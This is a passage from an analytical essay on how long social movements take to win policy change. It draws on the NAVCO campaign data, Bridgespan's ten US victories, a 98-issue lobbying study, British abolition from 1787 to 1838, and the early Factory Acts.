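The goals of these campaigns also tend to make them short, because a ruler can leave in a day. In NAVCO, the campaign against President Alberto Fujimori of Peru begins and ends in 2000. Protests followed a fraudulent election, and in September a television station aired a video of Fujimori's intelligence chief bribing a congressman. Ministers and legislators deserted the government, and in November Fujimori fled to Japan and faxed his resignation to Congress. The protesters had to agree only that Fujimori must go, whereas people who want a pension law have to agree on its terms, find a majority for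 it and make sure that officials apply it.

Reformers also usually face a government that will stay in office and have to live with what it concedes. Secession is closer to reform in this respect, since the state has to carry on without the territory it gives up. In NAVCO 1.0, no nonviolent secession campaign succeeded, and only four of the 41 violent ones did. Those figures measure success rather than speed, and losing territory is a much greater concession than most reforms, but they suggest that the record of removing rulers is a poor guide to other demands.

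Chenoweth and Kang (2026) point out in *The Major Episodes of Contention (MEC) data project* that most mass movements seek reform. Their new dataset covers 2,734 episodes worldwide between 1955 and 2018 and includes both reformist and more radical goals, so it is a better match for the history of policy change. However, an episode must last more than a week and involve at least 1,000 people, so the years of quiet organizing are still missing. They also relied on English-language sources, which probably miss many local protests.

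### Failed campaigns that nobody recorded

Dworschak (2023) argues in *Civil resistance in the streetlight* that NAVCO's first version probably missed many failed nonviolent campaigns, which would make nonviolence look more successful than it was. Historians may record a failed rebellion because it left thousands dead, while a peaceful campaign that the police break up in its first month may leave almost no trace.

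The political scientist Fabrice Lehoucq identified 13 South American campaigns missing from the dataset. Eleven were nonviolent, and only three of those succeeded. Chenoweth replied in 2016 that the dataset had omitted some cases, as first versions usually do, but that Lehoucq might have used different criteria for inclusion.

Dworschak tested how much such omissions could matter by rerunning one of Chenoweth and Stephan's main statistical models. The model used only 134 of the 323 campaigns, because the others lacked some of the necessary data. The excluded campaigns included 28 nonviolent ones that had failed. Dworschak estimated their missing data statistically, added one or more of these campaigns to the sample at random, and repeated the analysis 10,000 times for each number added. Adding just one of them made the advantage of nonviolence statistically insignificant in most runs.

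This is less damaging than it sounds, because one campaign in 135 can't change the size of an effect much. The original result was significant only at the lenient 10% level, so a small change was enough to make it statistically insignificant. The model also held the number of participants constant, although nonviolence is supposed to work partly by attracting large numbers. When Dworschak removed that control, the estimated advantage grew and withstood more added failures, but it remained sensitive to factors that the model left out. Dworschak concludes that the statistics are inconclusive, which doesn't mean that nonviolent resistance doesn't work.

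Chenoweth and Stephan had anticipated the objection and argued that the bias affects both violent and nonviolent campaigns, because many rebellions that governments crushed early are also missing from the data. They also tested an extreme assumption by counting half of the violent campaigns as failed nonviolent ones, and found that violent campaigns still did not have a higher success rate. Dworschak calls this a useful first step but notes that it compares raw success rates without allowing for other differences between the campaigns.

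The dispute has since widened beyond missing cases. Crabtree and Holbein (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, reanalyzed the same book and found misreported results and estimates that shifted with modest changes to the models. They see no clear basis for the claim that nonviolent campaigns are substantially more effective, though they deny that nonviolence backfires. Chenoweth and Stephan call the evidence for nonviolent resistance "surprisingly strong" in the title of an August 2026 working paper, which is listed in Chenoweth's *Data Projects* and appears to be a direct reply.

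If failed campaigns are missing from the data, the recorded success rates are too high, but the time that winning campaigns took is unaffected. For example, if another 20 nonviolent campaigns collapsed within weeks and went unrecorded for every 100 in Kalin's data, the success rate would drop from 30% to 25% within one year and from 51% to about 43% within three, assuming these shares are simple fractions of all campaigns. More recent campaigns probably have a lower chance of winning, since Chenoweth and Shay found that the success rate of nonviolent campaigns has declined since 2001.

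## Counts of reforms that were won, and of issues followed forward

Most movements want a law or a court ruling rather than a new government, so a count of reforms should be a better guide to how long they wait than a count of uprisings. *Betting on the Tortoise* (Foster, Solomon and colleagues, 2024), published by the Bridgespan Group, a consultancy that advises donors, examined ten national policy victories in the United States over the past century, some progressive and some conservative. For each victory, the study identified one or two lead organizations, which it calls intermediaries, and counted the years from a founding date to the win.

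| Victory | Lead organization or movement | Start | Win | Years |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sentencing reform | Alliance for Safety and Justice, Right on Crime | 2007 | First Step Act, 2018 | 11 |
| Same-sex marriage | Freedom to Marry | 2003 | *Obergefell v. Hodges*, 2015 | 12 |
| Disability rights | American Coalition of Citizens with Disabilities | 1974 | Americans with Disabilities Act, 1990 | 16 |
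| Legal abortion | Planned Parenthood, NARAL | 1955 | *Roe v. Wade*, 1973 | 18 |
| Social Security | Share Our Wealth | 1930 | Amendments to the Social Security Act, 1950 | 20 |
| Environmental protection | Nature Conservancy, Sierra Club | 1951 | Clean Water Act, 1972 | 21 |
| Women's suffrage | National American Woman Suffrage Association | 1890 | Nineteenth Amendment, 1920 | 30 |
| Gun rights | National Rifle Association | 1977 | *District of Columbia v. Heller*, 2008 | 31 |
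| Abortion restriction | National Right to Life Committee | 1974 | *Dobbs v. Jackson*, 2022 | 48 |
| Marijuana legalization | National Organization for the Reform of Marijuana Laws | 1970 | Presidential support for federal decriminalization, 2022 | 52 |

The mean is 25.9 years and the median is 20.5. The two longest cases account for most of the difference, since the other eight average just under 20 years.

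### How far to trust the ten dates

Several of the start dates are not founding dates. The National Rifle Association was founded in 1871, but the count starts in 1977, when opponents of gun control took over its leadership. The Sierra Club was founded in 1892, 59 years before the count starts for environmental protection. For sentencing reform, the wait depends on whether the count starts with the movement or the organization. Foster and colleagues write that a reform movement began to emerge in the late 1990s, which would make the wait about 20 years. But the Alliance for Safety and Justice formed only after California voters passed a sentencing measure in 2014, which would make the wait four years at most.

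Some of the end dates are just as doubtful. Huey Long launched Share Our Wealth in 1934, Congress passed the Social Security Act the next year, and the movement fell apart after Long's murder in 1935. The movement lasted about two years, but ending the count in 1950 makes it 20. The marijuana "win" is a president's statement of support. If success requires a law, ruling or amendment, that movement had still not succeeded after 52 years.

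These errors partly cancel out. If sentencing reform took 20 years, same-sex marriage 22 and Social Security one, and marijuana is left out, the remaining nine movements have a mean of 23 years and a median of 21. Counting the National Rifle Association and the Sierra Club from when they were actually founded raises the mean to 41 years but the median only to 22. The median of about 20 years is therefore fairly robust to these errors, though the figures for single movements are not.

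Every movement in the table won, so better dates would not remove the survivorship bias. Including the Fight for $15, which Foster and colleagues describe, would have reduced it a little. That movement began in New York in 2012, when 200 fast-food workers walked off the job to demand union rights and $15 an hour. By 2024, 14 states and the District of Columbia had reached that wage or scheduled it, but the federal minimum was still $7.25, where it had been since 2009. The average excludes this wait of almost 12 years without a federal victory.

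A sample of past wins can also make it look as if movements are winning faster than they used to. The two movements that began after 2000 took 11 and 12 years, while the eight older ones averaged 29.5. But a movement that began in 2003 could enter a study published in 2024 only if it won within 21 years, so the table leaves out any movement of the same age that had not yet won.

Nor does a win always last. The table credits one movement with *Roe* and another with *Dobbs*, which overturned it 49 years later.

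### Same-sex marriage

Same-sex marriage is the case Bridgespan knows best. In 1993 Hawaii's supreme court ruled that the courts could not summarily dismiss a suit by same-sex couples who wanted to marry. Opponents responded with a ban in the state constitution, and in 1996 Congress passed the Defense of Marriage Act. Vermont's high court told the legislature to enact either marriage or civil unions, and in 2000 the state chose civil unions. A court ruling made Massachusetts the first state to accept same-sex marriage in 2003, the year Freedom to Marry began. Advocates then lost narrowly in the courts of New York, Maryland and New Jersey. They won in California's supreme court in 2008, but voters undid the ruling that year. By 2009 courts in Connecticut and Iowa and legislatures in Vermont, New Hampshire and Maine had sided with them, but they lost 30 statewide ballot measures in a row before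 their first ballot victories in 2012. When *Obergefell* reached the Supreme Court in 2015, same-sex couples could marry in 37 states and the District of Columbia.

The campaign for same-sex marriage in the United States took 22 years from the 1993 Hawaii Supreme Court ruling to *Obergefell* in 2015, or 12 years from the founding of Freedom to Marry. Foster and colleagues count 88 smaller policy victories and at least 23 major setbacks in those 22 years. If success means an act of Congress, the end date is the Respect for Marriage Act of 2022, and the two periods are 29 and 19 years.

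The table uses the 12-year figure, which makes the organization look good. Marc Solomon, who co-wrote the study, was Freedom to Marry's national campaign director. The 12-year count leaves out the decade in which other people brought the Hawaii and Vermont cases, and probably most of the work behind the Massachusetts ruling too. It is still useful to a donor as a measure of how long a well-funded national group might need once others have done the early work. The 22-year figure is a better measure of how long the movement took.

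The state victories also came very unevenly. In the 16 years after the Hawaii ruling, courts or legislatures in six states approved same-sex marriage, not counting California, where the decision was undone in 2008. The total reached 37 six years later, though at the earlier pace it would have taken until around 2090.

Foster and colleagues argue that small wins like these add up to large ones, and they count an average of at least 40 small wins per national victory. Because they studied only national victories, they can't tell how many movements had small wins but never a large one. The Fight for $15 may turn out to be one of those movements.

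### Scores for success instead of years

One comparison did include movements that had fared badly. Harris (2021) wrote *Key Lessons From Social Movement History* for the Sentience Institute, which studies how people come to extend moral concern to new groups, especially farmed animals. The paper draws on the institute's five completed case studies, which cover British antislavery, Fair Trade, and the American movements against abortion, against the death penalty and for prisoners' rights. Harris added other researchers' work on children's rights, environmentalism, climate change and American antislavery.

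Harris rated each movement's success on four measures: change in institutions, change in individual behavior, change in public opinion, and acceptance by the institutions the movement had targeted. The overall score was the average of the four. Harris also estimated what share of its resources each movement had spent on various tactics, and where it stood on strategic choices such as confrontation versus cooperation. Harris then used rank correlation to check whether movements that scored high on one measure also tended to score high on another.

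The more successful movements had spent more on education and changing attitudes, and less on campaigns against companies. Harris also compared periods within movements and found signs that change was more likely when credible professionals argued for it before the general public joined. Members of Parliament, for instance, led the British committee against the slave trade. The American Anti-Slavery Society, by contrast, began with mass persuasion and won nothing for slaves until it changed its approach.

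The comparison offers almost no evidence on speed, because none of its four measures of success is a length of time. A movement that won in five years could receive the same score as one that won in fifty. The nearest thing to a finding is a footnote in Harris (2021), in *Social Movement Case Studies Methodology*, about the British climate group Extinction Rebellion. Its co-founder Roger Hallam had claimed in 2019 that successful episodes of civil resistance last three to six months. After three years of intermittent protest, the group had arguably achieved one of its three goals. Harris suggests that Hallam had drawn on movements led by the people who stood to benefit, such as the civil rights movement, whereas environmentalists mostly act for others. A simpler explanation is that an episode is only part of a movement, and the civil rights movement had been at work for decades before its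 famous campaigns.

Harris acknowledges that the statistics are weak. The sample was small, the scores were personal judgments, and Harris left out some significant correlations that seemed misleading. When a reader asked about multiple testing, Harris said the analysis was exploratory and did not adjust for it. The lack of adjustment matters because 43 metrics can form 903 pairs. Harris did not test them all, but about five in every 100 unrelated pairs will pass the usual 5% threshold by chance.

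Whether a movement counts as successful also depends on when someone judges it. In June 2021 Harris placed the American anti-abortion movement among the less successful ones. The Supreme Court decided *Dobbs* less than a year later, and Bridgespan then included the movement in its list of ten victories.

### Ninety-eight issues in Washington

Choosing the cases before anyone knows how they will end solves both problems. Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues (2009) did this for 98 federal policy issues in *Lobbying and Policy Change*. They sampled organizations from the reports that lobbyists must file by law, giving more weight to the most active. In interviews from 1999 to 2002, they asked a lobbyist at each organization to name the last issue he or she had dealt with. The answers ranged from famous issues, such as trade with China, to obscure ones, such as what Medicaid pays social workers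 in nursing homes. The researchers then followed every issue for about four years, whether or not anything happened.

| Outcome | After two years | After four years |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No change | 68 issues (69%) | 58 issues (59%) |
| Modest change | 13 (13%) | 13 (13%) |
| Significant change | 17 (17%) | 27 (28%) |

Most issues, then, saw no change within four years. Forty saw some change, 30 of them within the first two years. A researcher who looked only at those 40 would have reported that three-quarters of issues changed within two years, but the share among all the issues was 31%.

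In about two-thirds of the cases, lobbying had begun at least two years before the four-year study started, and on 62 of the 98 issues it began before the first two-year period and continued after it. The trade embargo on Cuba was typical. Farm interests that wanted to sell food there reintroduced their bill in every Congress from 2001 without coming close to passing it. The study therefore measures how often policy changes on issues that people are already lobbying on, and it doesn't show how long an issue takes to get from emergence to success.

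That rate seems to fall over time. Of the 98 issues, 31% changed in the first two years. Of the remaining 68, only ten, or 15%, changed in the next two. The easier issues may have changed first, just as the stronger uprisings may have succeeded first in the campaign data. The sampling could also contribute, since a lobbyist is most likely to be working on an issue when a decision is near.

A review from the Progressive Policy Institute said that more than half of the issues might have changed over a longer period. Four years of data cannot show whether they would have. If 15% of the remaining issues had continued to change every two years, half of the 98 would have changed soon after the sixth year, and only 17% would have been unchanged after 20. If the rate had instead kept halving, as it did between the first two-year period and the second, about 51% would still have been unchanged after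 20 years, and hardly any of those would ever have changed. The question needs a longer follow-up, such as *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later*, in which Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the same 98 issues to ask what has become of the winners.

Baumgartner and colleagues also disagree with Bridgespan about how change happens. They counted 27 significant policy changes and 13 modest ones, and all ten of the late changes were significant. They conclude that the theory of incremental policymaking does not fit what they saw. Some of the disagreement comes from what each side counts. When a state legalized same-sex marriage, its own law changed completely, while the national count of such states rose gradually. The difference matters in practice because a movement that works state by state can help some people early, while one that depends on a single act of Congress may achieve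 no policy change for decades.

Most of the 98 issues did not involve movements in the sociologists' sense. Many of the advocates were companies, trade associations and professional bodies, and some of them wanted to stop a reform. "Change" in the table is any change of policy, including one that a movement would have opposed. Still, citizen groups were active on many of the issues, and they did better than one might expect. On 16 issues, business had no allies against citizen groups that were allied with unions or professional associations, and business won nine and lost seven.

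Sides that wanted change had an estimated 32% chance of at least partial success within two years if they were rich relative to their opponents, compared with 17% if they were poor. After four years, the researchers found no significant effect of money. Money may bring some victories sooner without increasing their number, but the estimates are too imprecise to rely on.

The president mattered far more. The administration pushed for change on 12 of the issues, and significant change followed on seven of them within two years. It defended existing policy on 18 others, and one of those changed significantly within two years. Presidents may prefer fights they expect to win, which would make their influence look greater than it is. But one of the few significant changes on those 18 issues, the approval of a nuclear waste site at Yucca Mountain in Nevada, came after a new president reversed the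 previous one's position. The site's advocates did not have to become any stronger.

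## British abolition, 1787–1838

Counted from the founding of a London committee in 1787, the British campaign against slavery took 20 years to end the slave trade, 46 to win an act against slavery, and 51 to free most of the people the act covered. Committee minutes and Parliament's journals record the campaign, including the decades when policy didn't change. Following many issues for four years shows how often policy changes, but four years is too short to show what happens during such decades.

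| Clock starts | Act against the trade, 1807 | Emancipation Act, 1833 | End of apprenticeship, 1838 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Quaker committee, 1783 | 24 | 50 | 55 |
| London committee, 1787 | 20 | 46 | 51 |
| Anti-Slavery Society, 1823 | n/a | 10 | 15 |
| Agency Committee, 1831 | n/a | 2 | 7 |

The last row, with its two-year success, is close to the way campaign datasets count.

### Twenty years against the trade

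The first dated event in the Sentience Institute's chronology of the movement is *Somerset v. Stewart* (1772), in which an English court ruled that a master could not forcibly take an enslaved man out of the country. The ruling did not cover the colonies or the slave ships. Organized opposition began among the Quakers, a small Protestant sect, whose committee started distributing tracts and evidence in 1783. Jones (1998), in *The mobilisation of public opinion against the slave trade and slavery*, found that Quakers made up three-quarters of the London committee of 1787.

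The new committee campaigned against the slave trade but not against slavery itself. Some early supporters misunderstood this, and in August 1788 the committee declared that even a gradual abolition of slavery "never formed any part of the plan". Many abolitionists expected slavery to gradually die out anyway once planters could no longer buy replacements from Africa and had to treat their enslaved workers better.

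Manchester's abolitionists did much to make the cause a mass campaign. In December 1787 they started a petition, advertised it in newspapers around the country, and wrote to the mayor of every principal town asking for more petitions. In 1788 the Commons received more than 100 petitions against the slave trade, with over 100,000 signatures according to UK Parliament's *The history of petitions*. The government responded by ordering an inquiry, and the London committee immediately stopped encouraging petitions and turned to collecting evidence. Parliament limited how many captives a ship could carry for its size. In 1791 William Wilberforce, who led the cause in Parliament, moved to abolish the trade, but the Commons rejected his motion by 163 votes to 88.

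After this defeat, campaigners promoted a boycott of slave-grown sugar, which brought in many new supporters. In 1792 they sent the Commons 519 petitions signed by 400,000 people, according to Oldfield's *Popular politics and British anti-slavery* (1998). Henry Dundas, the home secretary, then persuaded the Commons to make abolition gradual, and it set 1796 as the date for ending the trade. The House of Lords insisted on hearing evidence itself, then postponed the hearings that summer. By August 1793 the abolitionists were complaining that it had heard only five days of evidence.

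By then Britain was at war with revolutionary France, mass petitioning looked revolutionary, and support fell away. Wilberforce kept bringing the question back, and in 1796 he lost by only 74 votes to 70 when a dozen supporters had gone to the opera, according to Understanding Slavery. The bill of 1805 was the eleventh to fail in 15 years, according to UK Parliament's *Parliament abolishes the slave trade*. African Business' *Slavery British MPs in their own words* (2011) includes an 1806 speech in which an MP complained that the House had taken no step towards abolition in the 14 years since voting for it.

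The abolitionists finally won by changing tactics. In 1806 the government introduced a bill to stop British traders from supplying slaves to foreign territories. Wilberforce and his allies seemed to take little interest in it, and their opponents realized too late how much of the trade it would end. It passed the Commons by 35 votes to 13 and the Lords by 43 to 18. In 1807 the prime minister, Lord Grenville, introduced a bill in the Lords to abolish the slave trade entirely. The Lords passed it by 100 to 34 and the Commons by 283 to 16, and it became law on March 25.

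### The lull and the turn against slavery

The movement went 16 years without a national organization against slavery itself. Its main effort in this period was a petition campaign in 1814, when 750,000 people signed against letting France revive its slave trade. Huzzey notes in *A Microhistory of British Anti-Slavery Petitioning* that this was an easy cause because even Caribbean slave owners could support it. In 1823, a Yorkshire newspaper editor wrote that readers commonly believed slavery had ended or was gradually ending.

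The Anti-Slavery Society, founded in London in 1823, asked only for better treatment and gradual emancipation. The Commons journal gives the wording of 225 petitions from that year, and none demanded immediate freedom. The government agreed to seek better treatment for the enslaved but relied on the colonies to provide it, which they did grudgingly. By 1830 the abolitionists' moderate approach had achieved little.

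Local activists, including many women's societies, were the first to lose patience with gradual abolition. At a meeting in Edinburgh in October 1830, the minister Andrew Thomson called for immediate abolition. A petition for it drew 22,000 signatures in the city, while a rival gradualist petition drew 1,000. The London society had already moved that way, and between November 1830 and April 1831 its supporters sent Parliament 5,484 petitions. Hansard's *Colonial Slavery* records Henry Brougham presenting 355 of them together without asking the House to hear them read.

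Parliament still did nothing, so in June 1831 the society set up the Agency Committee. The committee sent paid lecturers on regular circuits to preach that slavery was a crime before God and had to end at once. In six months they covered 173 towns in southern and western England. George Stephen, who helped run the committee, later estimated that the number of local societies rose from 200 to 1,200 in a year. Stephen had reason to exaggerate, but the petitions of 1833 make his estimate plausible.

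A rising by enslaved people in Jamaica then pushed Britain toward abolition. Planters had spent months holding angry meetings against abolition, and many of the enslaved concluded that Britain had already freed them and that their masters were hiding it. Shortly after Christmas 1831 they rose across the west of the island, led by Sam Sharpe, a Baptist preacher. The rising did more than £1 million of damage. By Jones's figures, 14 white people and 540 enslaved people died. White mobs then destroyed the missionaries' chapels. The missionaries went to Britain to explain what had happened, and churches that had stayed neutral joined the abolitionists. Parliament held two inquiries, according to the Jamaica Gleaner (2023).

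The abolitionists held back their campaign for part of 1832 to avoid endangering the Reform Act, which gave more men the vote and redistributed seats to the growing towns. At the election that followed, they asked candidates to pledge support for immediate emancipation. About 200 of the members elected had pledged to support it or were known to favor it, while the number of members tied to West Indian interests fell by half, to about 20.

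### The price of emancipation

Campaigners sent the Commons another 5,020 petitions in 1833. Drescher counts 5,252, with almost 1.5 million signatures. One petition carried the names of 187,000 women, gathered in ten days. A writer in the *Monthly Repository* (July 1833), a Unitarian magazine that opposed slavery, noted that the average petition had only 263 signatures, about the size of a religious congregation. The writer concluded that a "petition-manufacturing machinery" had been at work, and that the few, heavily signed petitions against the Corn Laws suggested stronger feeling. The point about organization is fair, but getting more than a million people to sign is still evidence of support.

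The government's first plan offered slave owners a loan of £15 million and required the freed people to work for their old masters for another 12 years as "apprentices". The owners eventually received a grant of £20 million instead. Thomas Fowell Buxton, who had succeeded Wilberforce as leader in the Commons, proposed cutting apprenticeship to one year but lost by seven votes, and the government then shortened the term itself. Under the final act, which became law on August 28, 1833, freed people could be made to work without pay for up to six more years (Anson and Bennett 2022, *The collection of slavery compensation, 1835–43*). The act covered more than 800,000 people.

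Enslaved people received none of the £20 million. The sum was about 40% of the Treasury's annual income and 5% of the country's GDP, according to The Conversation's *Tory MPs' historic family links to slavery raise questions about Britain's position* (2023). Anson and Bennett show that the government borrowed £15 million of it through a syndicate of London financiers and paid the rest in government stock.

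Most people enslaved in the British colonies waited five years for freedom after Parliament passed the Slavery Abolition Act in 1833, because the act first made them apprentices to their former owners. Planters went on flogging apprentices, and some stopped supplying food and clothing. Joseph Sturge, a Birmingham Quaker, went to the West Indies to collect evidence and returned in 1837 with James Williams, an apprentice who published an account of the abuse. In February 1838 only seven lords voted to end apprenticeship. The Commons refused by 269 votes to 215 in March. On May 22, with few members present, it agreed by 96 to 93, but the government had that vote overturned within a week.

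By then the abolitionists had sent the news across the Atlantic. The colonial assemblies had to govern people who might believe they were free, and the colonial secretary was urging the governors to give up apprenticeship. The assemblies ended it one by one, with Jamaica's among the last, and it was over on August 1, 1838.

### What filled the years

The House of Lords caused the clearest delay. If it had accepted the Commons' date of 1796, the slave trade would have ended nine years after the committee's founding instead of 20. Yet the Lords passed abolition easily in 1807, before any reform of Parliament. The main difference was that the prime minister now introduced the bill as government policy. This fits what Baumgartner and colleagues found about US presidents.

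War with France only partly explains the delay. It made popular agitation dangerous in the 1790s, but Britain was still at war with France when it abolished the slave trade in 1807. Wilberforce's bill would have passed the Commons during the war, in 1796, by 82 votes to 74 if the dozen missing supporters had voted, though it would still have needed the approval of the House of Lords.

The unreformed franchise mattered more for abolishing slavery than for abolishing the slave trade. After reform, the number of West Indian members in Parliament fell by half, from about 40 to about 20, but even 40 had been far too few to outvote the rest. The larger change was the arrival of about 200 members committed to emancipation, many of whom answered to newly enfranchised voters.

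The decision to attack the slave trade before slavery itself is the hardest to judge. It contributed to the 16-year lull, and the hope behind it proved false. Between 1807 and 1834 the enslaved population fell by 10.8% in Jamaica and by 25.3% in the newer sugar colonies, mainly because deaths exceeded births. But demanding emancipation in 1787 would have threatened property worth many millions of pounds, and even the narrower demand took 20 years to win. Asking for gradual emancipation for seven years after 1823 looks more like a mistake, since it won so little.

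### Whether abolition could have come sooner

Historians disagree about why Parliament gave way, which makes it hard to judge how much of the delay was avoidable. Eric Williams argued in *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944) that the sugar colonies had been in decline since American independence. Their soil was exhausted, they were heavily in debt, and they produced more sugar than their protected market could absorb. In his view, Britain gave up first the slave trade and then slavery because they were no longer profitable. If Williams was right, campaigners could have done little to speed up abolition.

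The trade figures count against this, at least for 1807. Seymour Drescher's *Econocide* (1977) argued that Parliament, under public pressure, damaged an economy that was still growing. According to a review essay in The New York Review of Books, Drescher showed that the value of West Indian trade rose sharply between the early 1780s and 1800, and that its share of British commerce peaked in the early nineteenth century and began its long decline only well after abolition. David Eltis, whose work the essay also reviews, estimated that if the British slave trade had stayed open, it would have carried at least 250,000 more Africans to the Americas between 1811 and 1830.

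Williams has a better case for 1833, when planters were in real difficulty. But the 1807 act had caused part of that difficulty by cutting off their supply of labor, and until 1834 the British colonies still exported more sugar than Cuba and Brazil combined. The merchants who stood to gain from the planters' ruin also did not lead the campaign. Commercial bodies that wanted cheaper access for East Indian sugar petitioned Parliament about the duties in 1823, but Jones found that none of them also petitioned against slavery. The reviewer does challenge Drescher to explain why so many people at the time thought the West Indies were declining. Even a false belief in that decline could have made it easier for members of Parliament to vote for abolition.

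Drescher himself attributes abolition to popular mobilization, which no other British reform cause matched. In 1833 signatures for immediate emancipation outnumbered those against by more than 250 to one. By his account, abolition could have come earlier, whenever the public was roused and Parliament was willing to listen, and 1792 was the obvious missed chance. But the largest petition drives and the victories often fell in different years, which is a problem for this explanation.

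| Years | Petitions | Result |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1788 | More than 100 | Inquiry, and limits on crowding in ships |
| 1792 | 519 | Commons votes for abolition by 1796, Lords stall |
| 1806–07 | No national drive | Abolition of the trade |
| 1823 | 225 | Promise of better treatment |
| 1830–31 | 5,484 | No act |
| 1833 | 5,020 | Emancipation Act |

Jones, who worked from the committee's minutes, found that the committee avoided a petition campaign for the 1806 bill, although UK Parliament's account describes the bill as the focus of a new one. The committee asked supporters to write to their MPs individually and make the letters seem spontaneous. Jones thinks open agitation could have wrecked the bill by alerting its opponents. Public opinion may still have mattered, since some candidates had promised at the 1806 election to support abolition.

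The last two rows show that nearly the same number of petitions failed in 1831 and succeeded in 1833, so something other than the petitioning must have changed. The Jamaican rising and the Reform Act both came between those dates, and one case is not enough to separate their effects. King's Collections' *Emancipation* treats public opinion, the revolt and the reformed Parliament as joint causes, and the evidence probably doesn't support a more specific conclusion.

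Those who stress resistance by the enslaved can point to the threat of another rising in Jamaica as well as to the timing. Jamaica held about 330,000 of the empire's 800,000 enslaved people, so another rising there would have been a disaster for the government. After 1831 the abolitionists could argue that immediate freedom was the safer course. Earlier revolts had not helped them in this way. Wilberforce had to postpone a motion when the enslaved people of the French colony of St. Domingue, now Haiti, rose in 1791, and a rising in Demerara in 1823 did not bring emancipation. By the time of the 1831 rising, the British public already wanted abolition and the churches had missionaries in Jamaica. The rising had also begun partly because news of the British campaign had reached the plantations.

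If resistance was decisive, a revolt on that scale might have brought emancipation a few years sooner had it come after antislavery societies spread in the mid-1820s. A revolt in the 1790s seems less likely to have freed the British colonies, when reports of violence in St. Domingue were scaring Parliament away from even the narrower step of abolishing the slave trade.

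## From the Factory Acts to the Wagner Act

In the autumn of 1830, Richard Oastler, a Yorkshire estate steward who also opposed colonial slavery, began a series of letters to the *Leeds Mercury* describing child labour in Yorkshire's mills as slavery. Children in Bradford's mills were working 13 hours a day with a half-hour break, and Oastler wanted a ten-hour limit for everyone under 21. Parliament passed the Ten Hours Act in 1847, so the movement took 17 years from his first letter.

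Factories were already decades old by 1830, though. Richard Arkwright patented his water-powered spinning frame in 1769, and in 1784 the Manchester magistrates resolved to stop apprenticing pauper children to mills that worked them at night or for more than ten hours a day. Workers' wait for protection was therefore much longer measured from the spread of factories than from the start of a movement to demand it.

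| Clock starts | First act, 1802 | Paid inspectors, 1833 | Ten Hours Act, 1847 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arkwright's patent, 1769 | 33 | 64 | 78 |
| Manchester magistrates' resolution, 1784 | 18 | 49 | 63 |
| Oastler's first letter, 1830 | n/a | 3 | 17 |

*A History of Factory Legislation* (Hutchins and Harrison, 1911) mentions earlier demands, including an 1818 petition from Manchester's cotton spinners for a day of ten and a half hours. Counting from that petition would give a wait of 29 years, but Hutchins and Harrison treat it as an isolated attempt and think the movement got no real hold on working people until 1830.

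### Laws without inspectors

The first act met little opposition. In 1802 Sir Robert Peel, a mill owner and the father of the later prime minister, persuaded Parliament to limit apprentices in cotton and woollen mills to 12 hours a day and to phase out their night work. Peel explained that his own mills were badly managed and that he had no time to fix the problems himself. Parishes were already responsible for these children, so Parliament regarded the measure as an extension of the poor law, and nobody had to concede that the state could regulate employers in general.

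Local justices of the peace were supposed to appoint two visitors to inspect the mills. According to Innes's *Origins of the Factory Acts*, a House of Lords committee found in 1819 that justices in many counties had appointed visitors at first, but appointments had tailed off. It also found that the visitors rarely reported and that owners increasingly failed to register their mills. Steam power had also made the act less relevant. Water mills in remote valleys had needed apprentices, but steam mills could be built in towns, where owners could hire children who lived with their parents. The act did not limit those children's hours.

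Robert Owen, a cotton manufacturer who had shortened hours in his own mill, drafted a bill in 1815 to protect child workers. Parliament took four years to pass it and weakened every important clause.

| | Owen's draft | Act of 1819 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Minimum age | 10 | 9 |
| Daily limit | 10½ hours for those under 18 | 12 hours for those under 16 |
| Mills covered | All textile mills with 20 or more workers | Cotton mills |
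| Enforcement | Paid inspectors | Justices of the peace |

Hansard records an MP telling the Commons in 1825 that the act had produced only two convictions, because it did not compel witnesses to attend.

Further acts in 1825 and 1831 still relied on complaints. An informer could collect half of a fine of £10 to £20, but outsiders had no right to enter a mill, and a worker who testified against an employer could expect not to find another job in the district. Many workers also profited from long hours. In 70 Lancashire mills, adult workers rather than the owners employed about half of those under 18, and a spinner who kept his young assistants late could produce more. Heavier fines, which many reformers wanted, would not have persuaded these workers to complain.

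### The ten-hours movement

Workers in the textile towns formed Short Time Committees, in which Tories such as Oastler worked with radicals and socialists. In April 1832 more than 12,000 people gathered at York, many after walking through the night in heavy rain. Michael Sadler, the movement's leader in Parliament, had introduced a ten-hours bill but lost his seat that year, and Lord Ashley took over. In 1833 the government sent a commission to investigate the mills. The committees boycotted the commission, which they saw as a delaying tactic, and the government then replaced Ashley's bill with its own.

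The Factory Act of 1833 barred children under nine from most textile mills. Once fully in force, it limited children under 13 to 48 hours a week and older workers under 18 to 12 hours a day. It also created four paid inspectors with the right to enter any mill.

The suggestion to appoint inspectors came to the commission from manufacturers, chiefly those who wanted to hold their competitors to the hours they already kept. The movement had not asked for inspectors, and Oastler's allies expected them to serve the owners. The *Leeds Intelligencer* called the posts "a lumbering affair". Hutchins and Harrison consider this provision the turning point of factory legislation. Although it came largely from employers, the movement had made some kind of law unavoidable.

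Each inspector had about 1,000 mills to cover. England did not register births until 1837, so inspectors relied on doctors to certify children's ages, but some of the certifiers were dentists or cow-doctors. A Glasgow boy obtained certificates from one doctor after another and sold them to other children. Magistrates also cut fines so far that breaking the law often paid. Around Rochdale, the usual fine was one pound.

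Even so, the law had some effect. The inspector Leonard Horner estimated in 1840 that about nine-tenths of mills observed the 12-hour limit for young people. Neighbors could see from the lighted windows if a mill ran late, but they could not tell how long a particular child had worked. The number of children in textile factories fell from 56,000 to 33,000 in the years after 1833, according to figures from the economist Clark Nardinelli cited in *Factory Acts*, a university wiki page. Some of that fall may not be real, since an 11-year-old with an inaccurate certificate counted as 13. Historians also disagree about whether the prosecutions succeeded. A. E. Peacock called them successful in the title of a 1984 article, but *Success or failure?* (Bartrip, 1985) disputed this.

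Parliament acted much faster on mine labour. In the spring of 1842 a commission reported that women and children were dragging coal trucks underground, harnessed to them by chains. Parliament banned women and young children from underground work the same year, a more drastic step than shortening the working day. The report horrified the public, but cost probably mattered too. Many coalfields employed no women underground, so mine owners there had little to lose, whereas a ten-hour day would have affected almost every textile mill.

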